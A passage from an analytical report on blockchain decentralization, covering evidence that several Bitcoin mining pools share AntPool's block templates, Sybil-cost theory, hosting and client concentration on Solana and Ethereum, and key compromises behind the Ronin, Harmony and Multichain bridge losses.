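Identifying the owner of an address can also be difficult. Coin Metrics' *Following Flows V* looked at addresses that seemed to belong to the exchange MEXC and received large payouts, particularly from AntPool. Other data sources linked many of them to Cobo, a Singapore custodian headed by a co-founder of F2Pool.

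### The same block template

The mining jobs that pools send out provide more direct evidence of who composes the blocks. A pool's block template is its list of transactions for the next block. Miners don't need the whole list, so the pool sends them 12 or 13 hashes, called Merkle branches, that summarise it. The first branch covers one transaction, the second covers the next two, the third the next four, and so on, up to 2,048 for the twelfth. If two pools send out the same branches, they are using the same template.

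b10c's *Block Template Similarities between Mining Pools* (2024) compares 690,000 jobs from 24 pools and pool configurations, collected between 1 June and 12 September 2024. One of the 24 was b10c's own test pool. Every five minutes b10c took the latest job from each and compared all 276 pairs.

Simply counting the matching branches would give too much weight to the early ones, which cover few transactions. b10c therefore gave the last branch a weight of 1/2, the one before it 1/4, and so on. If the shorter job has l branches, the similarity score is

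score = sum of (1/2)^(1 + l − i) over every position i at which the branches match

Suppose two jobs have ten branches each and the first seven match. The simple count gives 70%, but the score is only 1/16 + 1/32 + … + 1/1024, or about 12%. The table shows the average scores for some pairs.

| Pair | Average score |
|---|---|
| AntPool and Poolin | 99% |
| BTC.com and Poolin | 99% |
| AntPool and BTC.com | 98% |
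| SecPool and SigmaPool | 97% |
| Braiins and Ultimus Pool | 89% |
| SpiderPool and Binance Pool | 81% |
| AntPool and Braiins | 32% |
| Ocean (standard software) and CKPool | 1% |
| Ocean (data-carrying transactions excluded) and ViaBTC | 0% |

Ocean and CKPool are a baseline for unrelated pools that run ordinary software on well-connected machines. They choose from much the same transactions, but a branch changes completely if one transaction is different or two swap places. An average of 99% over three months is therefore very strong evidence of a common source. A low score is much weaker evidence of independence, because a proxy could shuffle the transactions and score close to zero.

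The 32% for AntPool and Braiins is harder to interpret. b10c suggests that the two templates came from separate but connected nodes with the same instructions about which transactions to favour. Some pools had already been seen moving the same low-fee transactions to the top of their blocks at the same time. In an April 2024 post quoted in No BS Bitcoin's *AntPool & Bitmain Acting as 'a Pool of Pools'*, b10c reported that several pools had the same custom priorities as AntPool. But nobody knew how similar the templates of two independent nodes would become if the nodes were only connected, and b10c proposed an experiment to find out.

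The relationships also changed during the study. BTC.com used the same template as Braiins and Ultimus for about 24 hours in June, and Binance Pool switched from SpiderPool's template to AntPool's on 23 August. Braiins sometimes passed on jobs from Foundry, AntPool's largest rival. Proxies can evidently change suppliers, just as miners can change pools, so a list of proxies may soon be out of date.

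The data showed some connection among nine pools, which together had mined 37.6% of the previous month's blocks, compared with Foundry's 31.3%. AntPool, BTC.com and Poolin, whose templates were almost always identical, had mined 26%. b10c cautioned that the data did not prove that a single entity was behind all nine. A shared template shows that one party composed the blocks, but that party could be a supplier with several independent customers. The closest the study comes to an explanation from a pool is a notice on Binance Pool's website, which called Ultimus a "Strategic Business Partner" that provided technical services.

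### The same mistakes

On 1 March 2025, boerst, the developer of a site that monitors mining jobs, noticed several pools sending out jobs for blocks that the network would have rejected. b10c's *Invalid mining jobs by AntPool & friends during forks* (2025) identifies three earlier episodes, all in December 2024. Each happened while two blocks were competing for the same place in the chain.

When a new block arrives, pools often start with a job for an empty block, which has no transaction fees, so its finder could claim only the 3.125 newly created bitcoins. On 6 December AntPool, Binance Pool and Poolin sent jobs for an empty block that claimed 3.28460944 bitcoins. The last job for the previous block, which had included fees, claimed the same amount, so the software had apparently kept an old number. Braiins and Ultimus made the same mistake but claimed 3.28466550.

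The amounts suggest that AntPool, Binance Pool and Poolin got their jobs from one source, and Braiins and Ultimus from a second, closely related one. Separate companies could have bought the same faulty software, but their installations would rarely arrive at the same amount to eight decimal places, because the fees depend on which transactions are in the template. The pools fell into the same two groups on 20 December and 1 March. On 10 December, only the first group sent invalid jobs.

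b10c now agreed with boerst that the same entity operated these pools, a stronger conclusion than in 2024. The faults support common operation of the servers, but they do not reveal who owns the companies. For some attacks, ownership may not matter. On 1 March at least five pools directed their miners to an invalid block for about 35 seconds, until Foundry found the next one. Whoever ran the faulty system was able to misdirect all their miners at once, and none of the smaller pools stopped it in time.

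### Bitcoin's shares with the pools grouped

mainnet.observer's *Mining Centralization Index (with proxy pools)* treats AntPool and its assumed proxies as one pool. It puts the group at about 40% of Bitcoin's mining power in May 2024, enough for a roughly even chance of reversing a payment after six blocks. The table compares the declared shares with grouped ones at two later dates. The April 2025 figures come from b10c, and the May 2026 ones are calculated from the list of pools in Hashrate Index's *Bitcoin Mining Pools Comparison*.

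| Date | Top two, declared | Top two, grouped | Top six, declared | Top six, grouped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | About 50% | Over 60% | 79% to 84% | Over 95% |
| Mid-May 2026 | 46% | 56% | 86% | 96% |

In May 2026, AntPool mined 15% of Bitcoin blocks under its own name, and six other pools assumed to belong to its group mined another 10% in total. Counting the group as one entity lowers the majority coefficient from 3 to 2 and the HHI-based effective number of pools from 6.1 to 4.9. The shares are consistent with a sample of 438 blocks, or about three days of mining. In a sample of that size, chance typically shifts the combined share of the two largest entities by 2.4 percentage points, so it probably does not explain their majority.

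Grouping does not always change the coefficient. In December 2023 Foundry and AntPool had a majority under their own names, so the coefficient was 2 with or without the proxies. The proxies still gave AntPool a better chance of attacking alone.

Membership is also uncertain. b10c left SpiderPool out of the group in April 2025 because there was too little evidence, and mainnet.observer's list does not include it either. By May 2026, SpiderPool had grown to 11% of the mining power. Including it would raise the group's share that month from 25% to 37%, above Foundry's 31%.

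In early October 2026, Hashrate Index listed Foundry with 26.6% of a week's blocks, AntPool with 21.0% and F2Pool with 16.4%. By these declared shares, Foundry and AntPool together were 2.4 percentage points short of a majority. If the proxies still had even a quarter of their share from May, the grouped coefficient would again be 2 rather than 3.

By then there were signs that the group no longer took all its jobs from one node. In July 2026 F2Pool found two competing blocks, and *F2Pool mines two blocks at height 956337* (2026) records that Poolin, Ultimus, Binance Pool and CloverPool (formerly BTC.com) switched from one to the other after about seven seconds, while AntPool did not. In *SpiderPool mines two blocks at same height 963853*, b10c (2026) describes a similar split within the group on 24 August and suspects that its members use different nodes that are connected to each other.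 This weakens the case for treating the pools as a single pool, but it does not show that they have become independent, because one operator can run several nodes.

Merge mining, in which miners use the same work to find blocks on Bitcoin and smaller chains, may provide an independent check on the AntPool findings. *Introducing the merge mining monitor* (2026) describes a new monitoring tool and a plan to test those findings with records from the smaller chains.

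### Validators with one owner

Several validators on a proof-of-stake chain can also have the same owner. Sultanik and colleagues give Binance's chain a coefficient of five for 2021 because they attribute to Binance three of the seven validators that made up a third of the stake.

Four entities would not have been enough if Binance ran only those three validators. Any four entities that included Binance would have had six validators, and no six held a third of the stake. If Binance secretly ran a fourth validator, the coefficient could have been lower. Sultanik and colleagues do not explain how they attributed the three validators to Binance, so the count of five is best read as an upper limit.

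Following payments can be misleading here too. Aldridge (2026), in *Where Does Ethereum Validators' Money Go?*, traced transfers from a sample of Ethereum's block producers through 76,855 wallets. The method treats the transfers as a random walk, so if 30% of a wallet's recorded transactions go to another wallet, the walk moves there next with 30% probability. The walk ends at any wallet with no recorded outgoing transactions. Aldridge found that most of the long-run probability collected in four wallets, none of which belonged to the three highest-earning miners.

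Those four may be exchanges where thousands of unrelated people sell their coins, which Aldridge does not rule out. Receiving money from a validator does not require the validator's keys, so these payments are much weaker evidence of common control than a single transaction that spends several pools' rewards. Aldridge did not identify the owners. One of the paper's test statistics is also blank.

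The data run from January 2019 to August 2023, so most of them come from the miners who produced Ethereum's blocks before September 2022, not from validators. The probabilities are based on the number of transactions rather than the amounts, so they do not show where most of the money went. Because the calculation includes only transfers between wallets in the sample, a wallet that sent everything to outsiders would look like an end point.

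### Why extra names are cheap

Sultanik and colleagues argue that blockchains anyone may join cannot become satisfactorily decentralized until someone finds a way to make extra identities costly without a central authority. They base this on a theorem in *Impossibility of Full Decentralization in Permissionless Blockchains* (Kwon, Liu and colleagues, 2019). That paper defines a Sybil cost as the extra amount one person must pay to run several nodes, compared with what several people would pay to run one each.

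If a node costs $10 a month, three nodes cost $30 whether they have one owner or three, so the Sybil cost is zero. A registration fee for each node wouldn't change this, because separate owners would pay it too. In practice, one owner can even pay less than three separate owners would, by running all three nodes on the same server.

Kwon and colleagues call a system decentralized if at least m participants run nodes and the most powerful has at most 1 + ε times the power of a participant at a chosen percentile. They list four conditions that together would guarantee this:

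- At least m nodes earn a profit.
- Participants gain nothing by handing their power to others.
- Large participants gain nothing by splitting their power among several nodes.
- The gap between the most powerful node and the one at the chosen percentile eventually closes.

Without a Sybil cost, the second and third conditions can both be met only if rewards are proportional to power. Small participants would join together if large nodes earned more per unit of power than small ones, and large participants would split up if large nodes earned less. But when rewards are proportional, everyone's power grows at the same average rate, so a small participant can catch up only through luck.

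The theorem puts an upper limit on the chance of that happening, and the limit approaches zero as the initial gap widens. In one simulation, a participant who started with a ten-thousandth of the largest participant's power had less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of ever matching it. The gap can be wider in practice. At Slush, a Bitcoin pool now called Braiins, the median miner had about a 16,000th of the largest miner's power.

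The theorem assumes that everyone maximises profit and reinvests the same proportion of it, and that nobody checks identities. If large miners spent more of their earnings and small ones reinvested more, the gap between them could close without luck. Despite the paper's title, Kwon and colleagues note that they showed full decentralization is very unlikely rather than impossible.

Their definition is also stricter than security requires. Suppose that 100 independent miners have 0.9% of the power each and 1,000 others have 0.01% each. The large miners are 90 times as powerful as the small ones, so the system fails any test that requires near-equality with the median miner. Yet an attacker would have to corrupt 56 miners to get a majority. The theorem therefore does not set an upper bound on the Nakamoto coefficient.

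### When extra names pay

With strictly proportional rewards, an owner neither gains nor loses by splitting, so the theorem alone does not predict that people will do it. Other rules in some systems do reward splitting. For example, certain chains have a fixed number of block producers who take equal turns however much support they have, so someone with enough votes to win three places can earn three times as much as with one. Kwon and colleagues found that a few of these chains, including EOS and TRON, had a partial Sybil cost. Owners could avoid this penalty by pretending that their nodes belonged to different people, which gave them a reason to hide the connection.

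Limits on pool size can have a similar effect. Cardano's reward system, in use since July 2020, aims for a set number of pools of equal size, and a pool's rewards stop growing once it reaches that size. An operator who wants to expand can open a second pool on the same servers. To discourage this, *Reward Sharing Schemes for Stake Pools* (2018), which proposed the system, makes a pool's rewards depend partly on how many of the operator's own coins back it. An operator who divides those coins among several pools makes each less attractive to other coin owners. The defence is weaker against operators who own many coins.

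The number of Cardano pools may not equal the number of operators. *Balancing Participation and Decentralization in Proof-of-Stake Cryptocurrencies* (2024) mentions a version of the Nakamoto coefficient, developed by Ovezik and Kiayias, that accounts for the stake of the operators behind the pools.

Extra names can even reduce a penalty. In restaking, one deposit backs several services, and its owner can lose it for attacking any of them. *On Sybil-proofness in Restaking Networks* (2025) gives an example in which an attack on one service needs 2.33 units of stake. Two attackers have 1 and 1.5 units, and under the penalty rule each loses 93% (2.33/2.5) of the stake they use. If the second attacker moves 0.1 units to another name and attacks with the remaining 1.4, the rate rises to 97% (2.33/2.4). The second attacker still loses less, 1.36 units instead of 1.40, because the rate applies to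 a smaller stake. The first loses 0.97 instead of 0.93.

The lack of a Sybil cost explains Binance's three validators better than it explains AntPool and its proxies. TheEnergyMag notes that many of the smaller pools started as independent businesses, so an identity check would probably have passed them as separate companies. If its account of the financing is right, they gave up some of their independence because they could not afford to bear bad luck alone. In Kwon and colleagues' terms, the second condition failed, because handing power to someone else had become more profitable than keeping it. To detect this, an investigator has to look beyond company registers to find out who finances the pools and who runs the servers that issue their jobs.

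## Shared cloud hosting, software and location

Validators with different owners can all stop at the same time if they rent machines from the same company, run the same software or operate under the same government. Among large chains, Solana is the easiest to study for these shared dependencies because its validators announce their network addresses to each other and the chain records the stake behind each validator. Anyone can look up which company owns each address and add up the stake that relies on that company.

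### Solana's hosting companies

The table combines four such counts, all weighted by stake. The Solana Foundation, a non-profit that supports the chain, published the first. The second comes from the *Solana Observatory for Network Decentralization Analysis* (SONDA), an open-source project that checks each address against four location databases. The third and fourth come from two validators.solutions reports, the *Solana Validator Data Centers and ASN Report* and the *Solana Validator Countries Report*.

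| Date | Largest host | Second host | Hosts with a third of the stake | Hosts with two thirds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | TeraSwitch, 24.3% | Latitude.sh, 21.4% | 2 | 7 |
| 31 March 2026 | TeraSwitch, over 33% | – | 1 | – |
| 5 November 2026 | TeraSwitch, 26.8% | Latitude.sh, 16.0% | 2 | 5 |
| 15 November 2026 | TeraSwitch, 27.2% | Cherry Servers, 14.4% | 2 | 5 |

The number of validators needed to reach a third of the stake barely changed over the same period. It was 20 in April 2025 and March 2026, and 19 in June 2026, according to validators.solutions' *Solana validator network report*. So an attacker corrupting validators one at a time would have needed to corrupt about 20 to halt the chain, while a failure at one or two hosting companies could have halted it.

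The HHI didn't reflect this. SONDA calculated an HHI of 1,425 by network provider and classed it as "competitive" because it was below 1,500. TeraSwitch's share was at least 33%, which alone contributes 1,089 to the index, and at most 37.7%, because the square of anything larger would exceed the whole index. SONDA tests for 33% rather than a third, so TeraSwitch may have been slightly too small to halt the chain alone.

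TeraSwitch's apparent decline since March may partly reflect a change of data source, because collectors group addresses differently. Cherry Servers, for example, runs at least seven autonomous systems, which are networks with their own routing numbers. The largest ranks sixth among networks on validators.solutions, with 4.7% of the stake, but the company as a whole ranks second. Reaching two thirds of the stake takes eight networks but only five companies.

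The shares can also change quickly. Between 5 and 15 November, Latitude.sh fell from 16.0% to 9.5% and lost five validators, while the French host OVH rose from 2.5% to 8.7% and gained two. Either a very large validator changed hosts or the site changed the label on its address.

### A share of nodes is not a share of votes

Ethereum is much harder to measure. Its register lists validators and their deposits but not the machines they run on. Researchers can crawl the network to find machines, called nodes, but cannot see how many validators each one runs, which may be thousands or none.

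Neumueller, a researcher at the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, mapped Ethereum's nodes to estimate the network's electricity use. His *Ethereum After the Merge* replaced theoretical assumptions with data on the nodes' locations and hardware. The Block's *Cambridge research puts 31% of Ethereum node activity in the US* (2026) reports that about 39% of node activity was in the European Union and that nodes clustered on three hosts, Hetzner, Amazon and OVH. The article compares the 31% US share with the one-third threshold for stopping finality, but that threshold applies to stake, and Neumueller cautioned that nobody knows precisely how many validators run behind any given node.

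The difference can be large on Solana. In April 2025, TeraSwitch hosted 108 validators with 24.3% of the stake, while Vultr, another cloud company, hosted 106 with 3.2%. Amazon hosted four validators with 6.0% of the stake, and Google's cloud hosted 71 with 3.5%. The United States had 26% of the validators and 17% of the stake.

Node counts also depend on which nodes the crawler includes. In April 2024 the tracking site Ethernodes listed 3,348 Ethereum nodes at hosting companies, and Amazon hosted a third of them. With a filter that removed nodes without an up-to-date copy of the chain, Ethernodes listed 2,397, and Amazon's share fell to 18%. About 70% of the removed nodes were Amazon's. The filtered list is more relevant because a node that is out of date can't vote usefully. Hetzner ranks first on that list with 25%, once its two entries are added together.

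Some published percentages of "validators" are probably percentages of machines. Four Pillars' *is ethereum really a world computer* attributes 6.5% of all Ethereum validators to Hetzner, 5.1% to OVH and 10.8% to three American home internet providers. If the 10.8% were a share of the ether staked in September 2026, customers of those three providers would be staking 4.7 million ether from home, nearly as much as Bitmine. It is more plausible that the figure is a share of machines. Among professional validators, for whom Four Pillars gives separate figures, the American share drops to 26%, while Singapore's rises to 7% and Hong Kong's to 6%.

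Researchers can estimate the number of validators behind a node from the network channels it joins when its validators are on duty. Motepalli, Garg and colleagues (2025) tried this in *GPoS*, a study of five proof-of-stake chains. Their method could detect at most 62 validators per node, so a machine with 5,000 would count the same as one with 62. This makes large operators look much smaller than they are. The method also misses nodes that refuse incoming connections.

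### Countries and the pull of low latency

On Solana, Germany had 23.6% of the stake in April 2025 and the United States had 17.4%. SONDA's list for 31 March 2026 has Germany at 32.6%, the Netherlands at 25.1% and the United States at 9.9%, although its commentary ranks the United States second. On 5 November 2026, validators.solutions put the largest country's share at 35.2%, enough for its government to halt the chain if it could switch off every validator there.

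Validators have a financial reason to cluster. The Solana Foundation attributes the clustering on Solana to two incentives. The chain rewards validators for voting quickly, so they move to a few large cities with fast connections. Validators also earn more if they are close to one of the servers that Jito, a software company, runs to assemble profitable blocks. Ethereum's validators gather around the Atlantic for similar reasons, according to *Prisoners of Geography 2.0*, a post on the forum of the research group Flashbots.

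The Solana Foundation expected DoubleZero, a private fibre network, to let validators spread out without losing speed. By the end of March 2026, it connected validators with 47.2% of the stake. But the share of stake in Germany and the Netherlands had meanwhile risen from 38% to 58%, so DoubleZero had not yet reversed the clustering. It is also a new dependency shared by validators with well over a third of the stake. The danger depends on whether they would switch back to the public internet automatically if DoubleZero failed.

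### Client programs

An Ethereum node needs two programs, an execution client that processes transactions and a consensus client that follows the voting. In 2025 ChainCatcher reported Ethernodes figures for 10,475 execution nodes, of which 51.7% ran Geth and 26.5% ran Nethermind. These are shares of nodes, so they do not show whether Geth's users held a third, half or two thirds of the stake.

According to the Solana Foundation, about 92% of Solana's stake ran on Agave or Jito's version of it in April 2025, and about 7% ran on Firedancer, which comes from a separate team. *Solana decentralization facts and figures*, by Helius, a company that sells Solana infrastructure, puts Jito's version alone at 88%. A bug in the code that Agave and Jito's version share would affect both. The Firedancer program in use at the time was a hybrid that also contained Agave code, so some bugs could have hit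 nearly all of the stake at once. Solana's coefficient, counted by client code, was therefore 1.

Even independent clients may depend on the same tools. Sultanik and colleagues describe how nodes on the Polkadot chain failed in 2021 because of an update to the Rust compiler, which translates code written in the Rust programming language into a form that machines can run. Listing Polkadot's clients, hosts and countries would not have revealed that weakness.

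### Internet providers and Bitcoin

Internet providers are also a shared dependency because they carry messages between nodes. In 2022 Sultanik and colleagues reported that 60% of Bitcoin's traffic had passed through three providers for at least five years. They took the figure from a 2017 study of routing attacks, so it describes an earlier network. Bitcoin's messages were unencrypted, so any provider on the route could read them and choose which to drop, but it could not alter a payment without invalidating its signature.

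Share of traffic also differs from share of mining power. Dropped messages matter most when they isolate the few nodes through which mining pools connect to the network. The miners then waste some of their power on outdated blocks, so an attacker needs less power for a majority attack. Sultanik and colleagues calculated that a delay of a few minutes would lower the threshold to 40% of the mining power, and a delay of just under an hour could lower it to 20%. An internet provider could therefore lower Bitcoin's Nakamoto coefficient without owning any mining machines.

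### Brown's infrastructure model

Brown extended the minimum Nakamoto coefficient to infrastructure. He treated Ethereum's two kinds of client as separate subsystems and grouped the clients in each by program and by country. He recorded the distributions daily for about 90 days from 23 May 2023. The table shows his average HHIs as effective numbers.

| Distribution of nodes | Average HHI | Effective number |
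|---|---|---|
| Consensus nodes by country | 0.16 | 6.3 |
| Execution nodes by country | 0.22 | 4.5 |
| Consensus nodes by client | 0.29 | 3.4 |
| Execution nodes by client | 0.46 | 2.2 |

The United States had 34% of consensus nodes and 44% of execution nodes. Brown notes that both shares exceed the one-third threshold for disrupting the chain, but that threshold applies to stake, and he was counting nodes. Every working node needs both a consensus program and an execution program, usually on the same machine, so the two shares should be close. The ten-point difference suggests that the crawlers found different sets of machines.

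The model measures each dependency separately and treats the entities within each as independent. It would not show, for example, that the same American company hosts most of the nodes running one client. As a remedy, Brown suggests giving every pair of entities a coordination score from 0 to 1, an idea he credits to Vitalik Buterin. Like Leinster and Cobbold's table of similarities, these scores would need evidence for every pair.

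### Measuring distance with GPoS

Motepalli and colleagues include distance in the measure itself. For each pair of validators they calculate a closeness score,

dᵢⱼ = 1 − (distance between i and j)/(largest distance between any two validators)

and multiply it by the two validators' shares of the vote. The products form a table of links. Each validator then gets a centrality score, which is high if it has strong links to other validators with high scores. (In mathematical terms, the scores are the table's principal eigenvector.) The final measure is the Gini coefficient of these scores, so a high value means that a few large, nearby validators dominate.

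The values for Aptos, Avalanche, Ethereum, Solana and Sui ranged from 0.527 to 0.941, and Ethereum's was the highest. Avalanche's value of 0.804 excludes the 32% of its stake whose location was unknown.

The measure divides by the largest distance, so it can't detect a uniform change in scale. If every validator on a worldwide chain moved to a single country and kept the same relative positions, all the distances would shrink in proportion and the score would stay the same. This matters little when comparing chains that already span the globe, but the measure can't confirm that they do. It also ignores who owns the data centres, so two sites on different continents count as far apart even if one company could switch off both.

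The GPoS proposal itself would give extra votes to remote validators. For each validator, the software adds up the distances to the nearest others that, together with it, hold two thirds of the stake. Dividing this sum by the largest such sum on the chain gives a location score gᵢ between 0 and 1. With sᵢ as the validator's share of the stake, its weight is

ωᵢ = λsᵢ + (1 − λ)gᵢ

and its voting power is its weight divided by the total of all the weights. At λ = 1 this is ordinary proof of stake. With λ at 0.5, the measure of concentration fell by between 41% and 50% on the five chains, and by 45% on average. No validator moved in this calculation. The votes shifted among existing machines, so a host or government could still switch off the same machines as before, though their share of the vote would be different.

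Motepalli and colleagues also emulated the system on 64 virtual machines with realistic network delays. The HotStuff voting protocol handled 160,000 transactions a second in every configuration. Delays varied more under CometBFT, another voting protocol, in which messages pass through several machines.

They argue that keeping λ at 0.5 or more ensures that stake counts for more than location, and that an attacker with many tiny validators would gain little. The published formula does not guarantee either. The stake shares add up to 1, but the location scores can add up to far more. Suppose that 100 validators have 1% of the stake each and an average location score of 0.5. At λ = 0.5, the stake terms add up to 0.5 and the location terms to 25, so location accounts for 98% of the voting power.

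An attacker could then rent machines in 26 places remote enough to score 1 and put almost no stake behind them. They would add 13 to the existing total weight of 25.5, giving the attacker 13/38.5, or 34%, of the vote, which is enough to halt the chain. The proposed penalties for false coordinates would not help, because the attacker wouldn't have to lie about the locations. Scaling the location scores to add up to 1 would limit their combined influence to half of the vote at λ = 0.5, but that is still more than the third needed to halt the chain. A high minimum stake per validator would be a better defence. Motepalli and colleagues found that an attacker would need at least as much stake under GPoS as under ordinary proof of stake, but they assumed the current distribution of validators. They leave a formal proof of security to future work.

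### When Hetzner removed Solana's validators

The clearest test of shared hosting came in November 2022, when Hetzner blocked Solana validators from its servers. In August 2022, the analysis firm Messari had estimated that 95% of Solana's nodes were in data centres and that Hetzner hosted 42% of those, according to ForkLog's *Messari researchers flag centralisation of Ethereum and Solana nodes*. Hetzner therefore hosted about 40% of all Solana nodes, more than the one-third threshold.

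On 2 November more than 1,000 validators went offline, again about 40% of the total according to *What Happened When Hetzner Banned Solana Validators*. They held only 20% of the stake according to the Solana Foundation (2023), or 22% according to The Block's *1,000 Solana validators go offline as Hetzner blocks server access*, and the chain kept running. Solana would have stopped if they had also held about 40% of the stake, so an analyst who relied on the node count would have wrongly predicted a halt.

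The chain was still in more danger than usual, because 20% to 22% of the stake was already offline and losing another 11% to 13% would have halted it. At the time of the Solana Foundation's report the following March, the chain's halting coefficient was 31 by validator and 3 by data-centre network. A coefficient calculated before an outage overstates how many further failures a chain can survive during the outage.

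### When software failed

Two failures in 2023 did more damage. On 25 February, Solana's performance degraded so badly that validators had to restart the network the next day. The cause was still under investigation when the Solana Foundation published its report in March, so the failure doesn't prove there was a client bug. But the Foundation thought that wider use of several clients might have prevented or shortened it. At the time, 16% of the stake used Jito's client, and most of the rest used the original client on which Jito's was based.

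Brown recounts that a bug in a consensus client stopped Ethereum from finalising blocks for a time in May 2023. He does not give the share of stake affected, but more than a third must have failed to vote correctly or in time. His sample began later that month and gave consensus clients an average Gini coefficient of 0.57, which he called "a reasonably safe level of client diversity". That assessment seems inconsistent with a bug having just stopped finality. The Gini coefficient is also a poor basis for it, because it does not show whether any one client has a third of the stake, which is the relevant threshold.

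A hosting company can stop only its own customers, but a faulty client program can also affect validators that run other clients, for example by flooding them with messages or old data that they have to process. A bug in a client can therefore take more than that client's share of the stake offline.

### Stopping validators and using their keys

Hetzner's action stopped validators from voting but did not let the company vote in their place, so it is relevant to the blocking number, not the authorising number. In the April 2025 count, two companies hosted enough of Solana's stake to halt the chain, but finalising blocks of their choice would have taken seven, all with access to their customers' keys. By November 2026, the numbers were two for halting and five for finalising.

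Whether a host has that access depends on how its customers store their keys. A validator signs votes continually, so its voting key must be available to a running machine. A host that controls the machine may be able to copy the key, unless the operator keeps it on separate hardware or in another company's data centre. The key that withdraws the deposit can stay offline, so a thief who has only the voting key can vote as the validator but can't withdraw the deposit.

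An internet provider can usually delay or drop votes but cannot sign them. A government can order a host to disconnect machines, and may also be able to force operators on its territory to sign. The client program has the most direct access because it produces the signatures. A malicious update could make every validator that installed it sign whatever the attacker wanted, without the keys leaving their owners' machines. A bug could have a similar effect. If a client with two thirds of the stake accepted an invalid block, its users would finalise that block while everyone else rejected it. Client software therefore belongs in both counts, whereas most hosting and network failures belong only in the blocking count.

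### How quickly operators can move

Defenders of shared hosting can point out that validators are free to leave. Nearly all of those that Hetzner disconnected were running in other data centres within a few days, according to the Solana Foundation, and almost all of the stake was back within a few weeks. It helped that their owners evidently still had their keys and did not have to wait for Hetzner to restore the service.

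Few operators left Hetzner before they had to. According to The Block's *Host of 10% of Ethereum nodes prohibits crypto usage, discussing consequences*, Hetzner stated publicly in August 2022 that its terms forbade customers to run even one node, and that it could lock the accounts of those who did. Operators had more than two months to move, yet Hetzner hosted about 40% of Solana's validators in both August and November. Each operator saved money by staying with a cheap host, while the risk of a halt fell on everyone who used the chain.

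A halted chain can resume before all the affected validators have moved to other hosts. If TeraSwitch and Latitude.sh had both failed in April 2025, 45.7% of the stake would have gone offline. Agreement would have become possible again once operators with 12.4% of the stake had restarted elsewhere. The remaining validators could also have agreed to restart the chain without the missing ones, a remedy that the Solana Foundation describes. Either would probably have taken hours or days, and nobody could have relied on a new payment in the meantime.

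Moving in a hurry is riskier on Ethereum. An operator who has lost contact with a machine cannot be sure it has stopped. If the operator starts a copy of the validator elsewhere and the old machine comes back, the two may sign conflicting votes, for which the protocol can confiscate part of the deposit. Waiting also loses the operator money if more than a third of the stake is offline, because the protocol soon starts to drain the deposits of absent validators.

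Moving to another host doesn't necessarily reduce concentration either. In April 2025, less than two and a half years after Hetzner's customers had moved elsewhere, two other companies hosted 45.7% of Solana's stake, twice the share Hetzner had taken offline. Being able to leave also does little to protect customers from a host that misuses their keys, since the host could sign with them before anyone noticed.

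## Thefts from systems with several keyholders

Most hosting failures affect only the blocking number, but a thief has to reach the authorising number. Four large losses show how far that number can fall below k when the keys or their holders depend on the same thing. These systems are also the closest working counterpart to several parties holding the keys to AI compute.

Three of the four were bridges, services that let people use a coin from one blockchain on another. A bridge locks the original coins in an account and, on the second chain, issues tokens that work like IOUs. Whoever can authorise withdrawals from that account can take the coins behind every IOU. The fourth was a wallet belonging to Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange.

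The two middle columns of the table give the authorising number, counted by key owner in the first and by shared dependency in the second. When staff hold keys for their employer, the employer counts as the owner.

| Case | Approvals needed | Fewest owners | Fewest dependencies | Approximate loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ronin, March 2022 | 5 of 9 | 2 | 1 | $625 million |
| Harmony's Horizon bridge, June 2022 | 2 of 5 | 1 | 1 | $100 million |
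| Multichain, July 2023 | Unstated | Unknown | 1 | Over $127 million |
| Bybit, February 2025 | 3, total unstated | 1 | 1 | $1.4 to $1.5 billion |

### Ronin's forgotten permission

Ronin belongs to Sky Mavis, the company behind the game Axie Infinity. Withdrawals from its bridge needed signatures from five of nine validators, and Sky Mavis ran four of the nine. According to Ronin's post-mortem, *Back to Building*, the attacker deceived an employee, got into the company's systems and took control of those four validators.

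The fifth signature came from Axie DAO, a separate organisation connected with the game. In November 2021 Sky Mavis was struggling with a surge of users and asked Axie DAO to help distribute free transactions. Axie DAO gave the company permission to sign on its behalf. The arrangement ended in December, but nobody withdrew the permission, and the attacker used it from inside Sky Mavis's systems the following March.

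If validators are counted by owner, a withdrawal needed the approval of two parties, because Sky Mavis needed one validator besides its own. The old permission reduced that number to one, so the March withdrawals could go through without anyone at Axie DAO making a mistake or even knowing about them.

The attacker took 173,600 ether and 25.5 million USDC, a coin pegged to the dollar, in two transactions. Together these were worth over $625 million, according to Blockworks' *Sky Mavis’ Ronin Network Bridge Exploited for Over $625M*. Sky Mavis had no proper system for tracking large withdrawals and discovered the theft six days later, when a user could not withdraw 5,000 ether.

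### Harmony's five keys

The Horizon bridge had five keys and needed only two approvals (Halborn, *Explained*). Its owner, the blockchain company Harmony, said in a statement quoted by Security Affairs that it had stored the keys itself, encrypted them twice, and ensured that no single machine could read more than one. The attacker still decrypted several of them. *Hackers just stole $100 million in crypto from Harmony’s Horizon bridge* (Kharif and Shukla, 2022) puts the loss at about $100 million.

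Harmony had held all the keys itself, on separate machines. This protected them against the theft of one computer, but not against an intruder who could move through the company's systems. A higher threshold would have made the intruder's work harder, but the intruder would still have had to break into only one organisation.

The low threshold was public knowledge. Rekt's *Harmony Bridge* reports that a critic publicly pointed out the bridge's weak security in early April, just after the Ronin theft was disclosed and more than two months before the theft from Harmony.

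Much of the rest of the story depends on Harmony's word. *Kill Chain*, diffuser's July 2026 review for a cybersecurity newsletter, grades each stage of the attack by the quality of the evidence. Several independent sources confirm the withdrawals and the laundering that followed. But only Harmony's post-mortem supports the claim that the attacker got in by tricking a developer into installing malicious software, and it doesn't identify the software.

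### Multichain's cloud account

Multichain used multi-party computation (MPC) in its bridge to let several machines sign jointly without assembling the key. Its statements about the 2023 losses do not give the number of machines or how many were needed to sign.

Fantom Foundation, which runs another blockchain and had deposited coins in the bridge, sued Multichain in Singapore. It alleged that the terms of use had promised machines "incapable of one-person control". Multichain did not take part in the case and lost by default, so the Singapore High Court awarded damages without deciding whether the allegation was true (*Fantom Foundation Ltd v Multichain Foundation Ltd and another*, 2024).

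Multichain said that all its MPC machines had been running under the personal cloud account of its chief executive, Zhaojun. After Chinese police took Zhaojun away on 21 May 2023, the team learned from the machines' operators that their access no longer worked, according to the statement quoted in Crowdfund Insider's *Multichain Halts Operations as CEO Zhaojun’s Sister Now Detained by Chinese Authorities* (2023).

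The bridge kept operating for more than six weeks because the machines signed automatically. On 7 July someone moved most of the locked coins to unknown addresses. Zhaojun's sister reported that the cloud platform had recorded a login from Kunming, China, and a series of transfers. Two days later she moved the remaining coins to her own addresses, which the team described as an attempt to protect them. Police detained her on 13 July.

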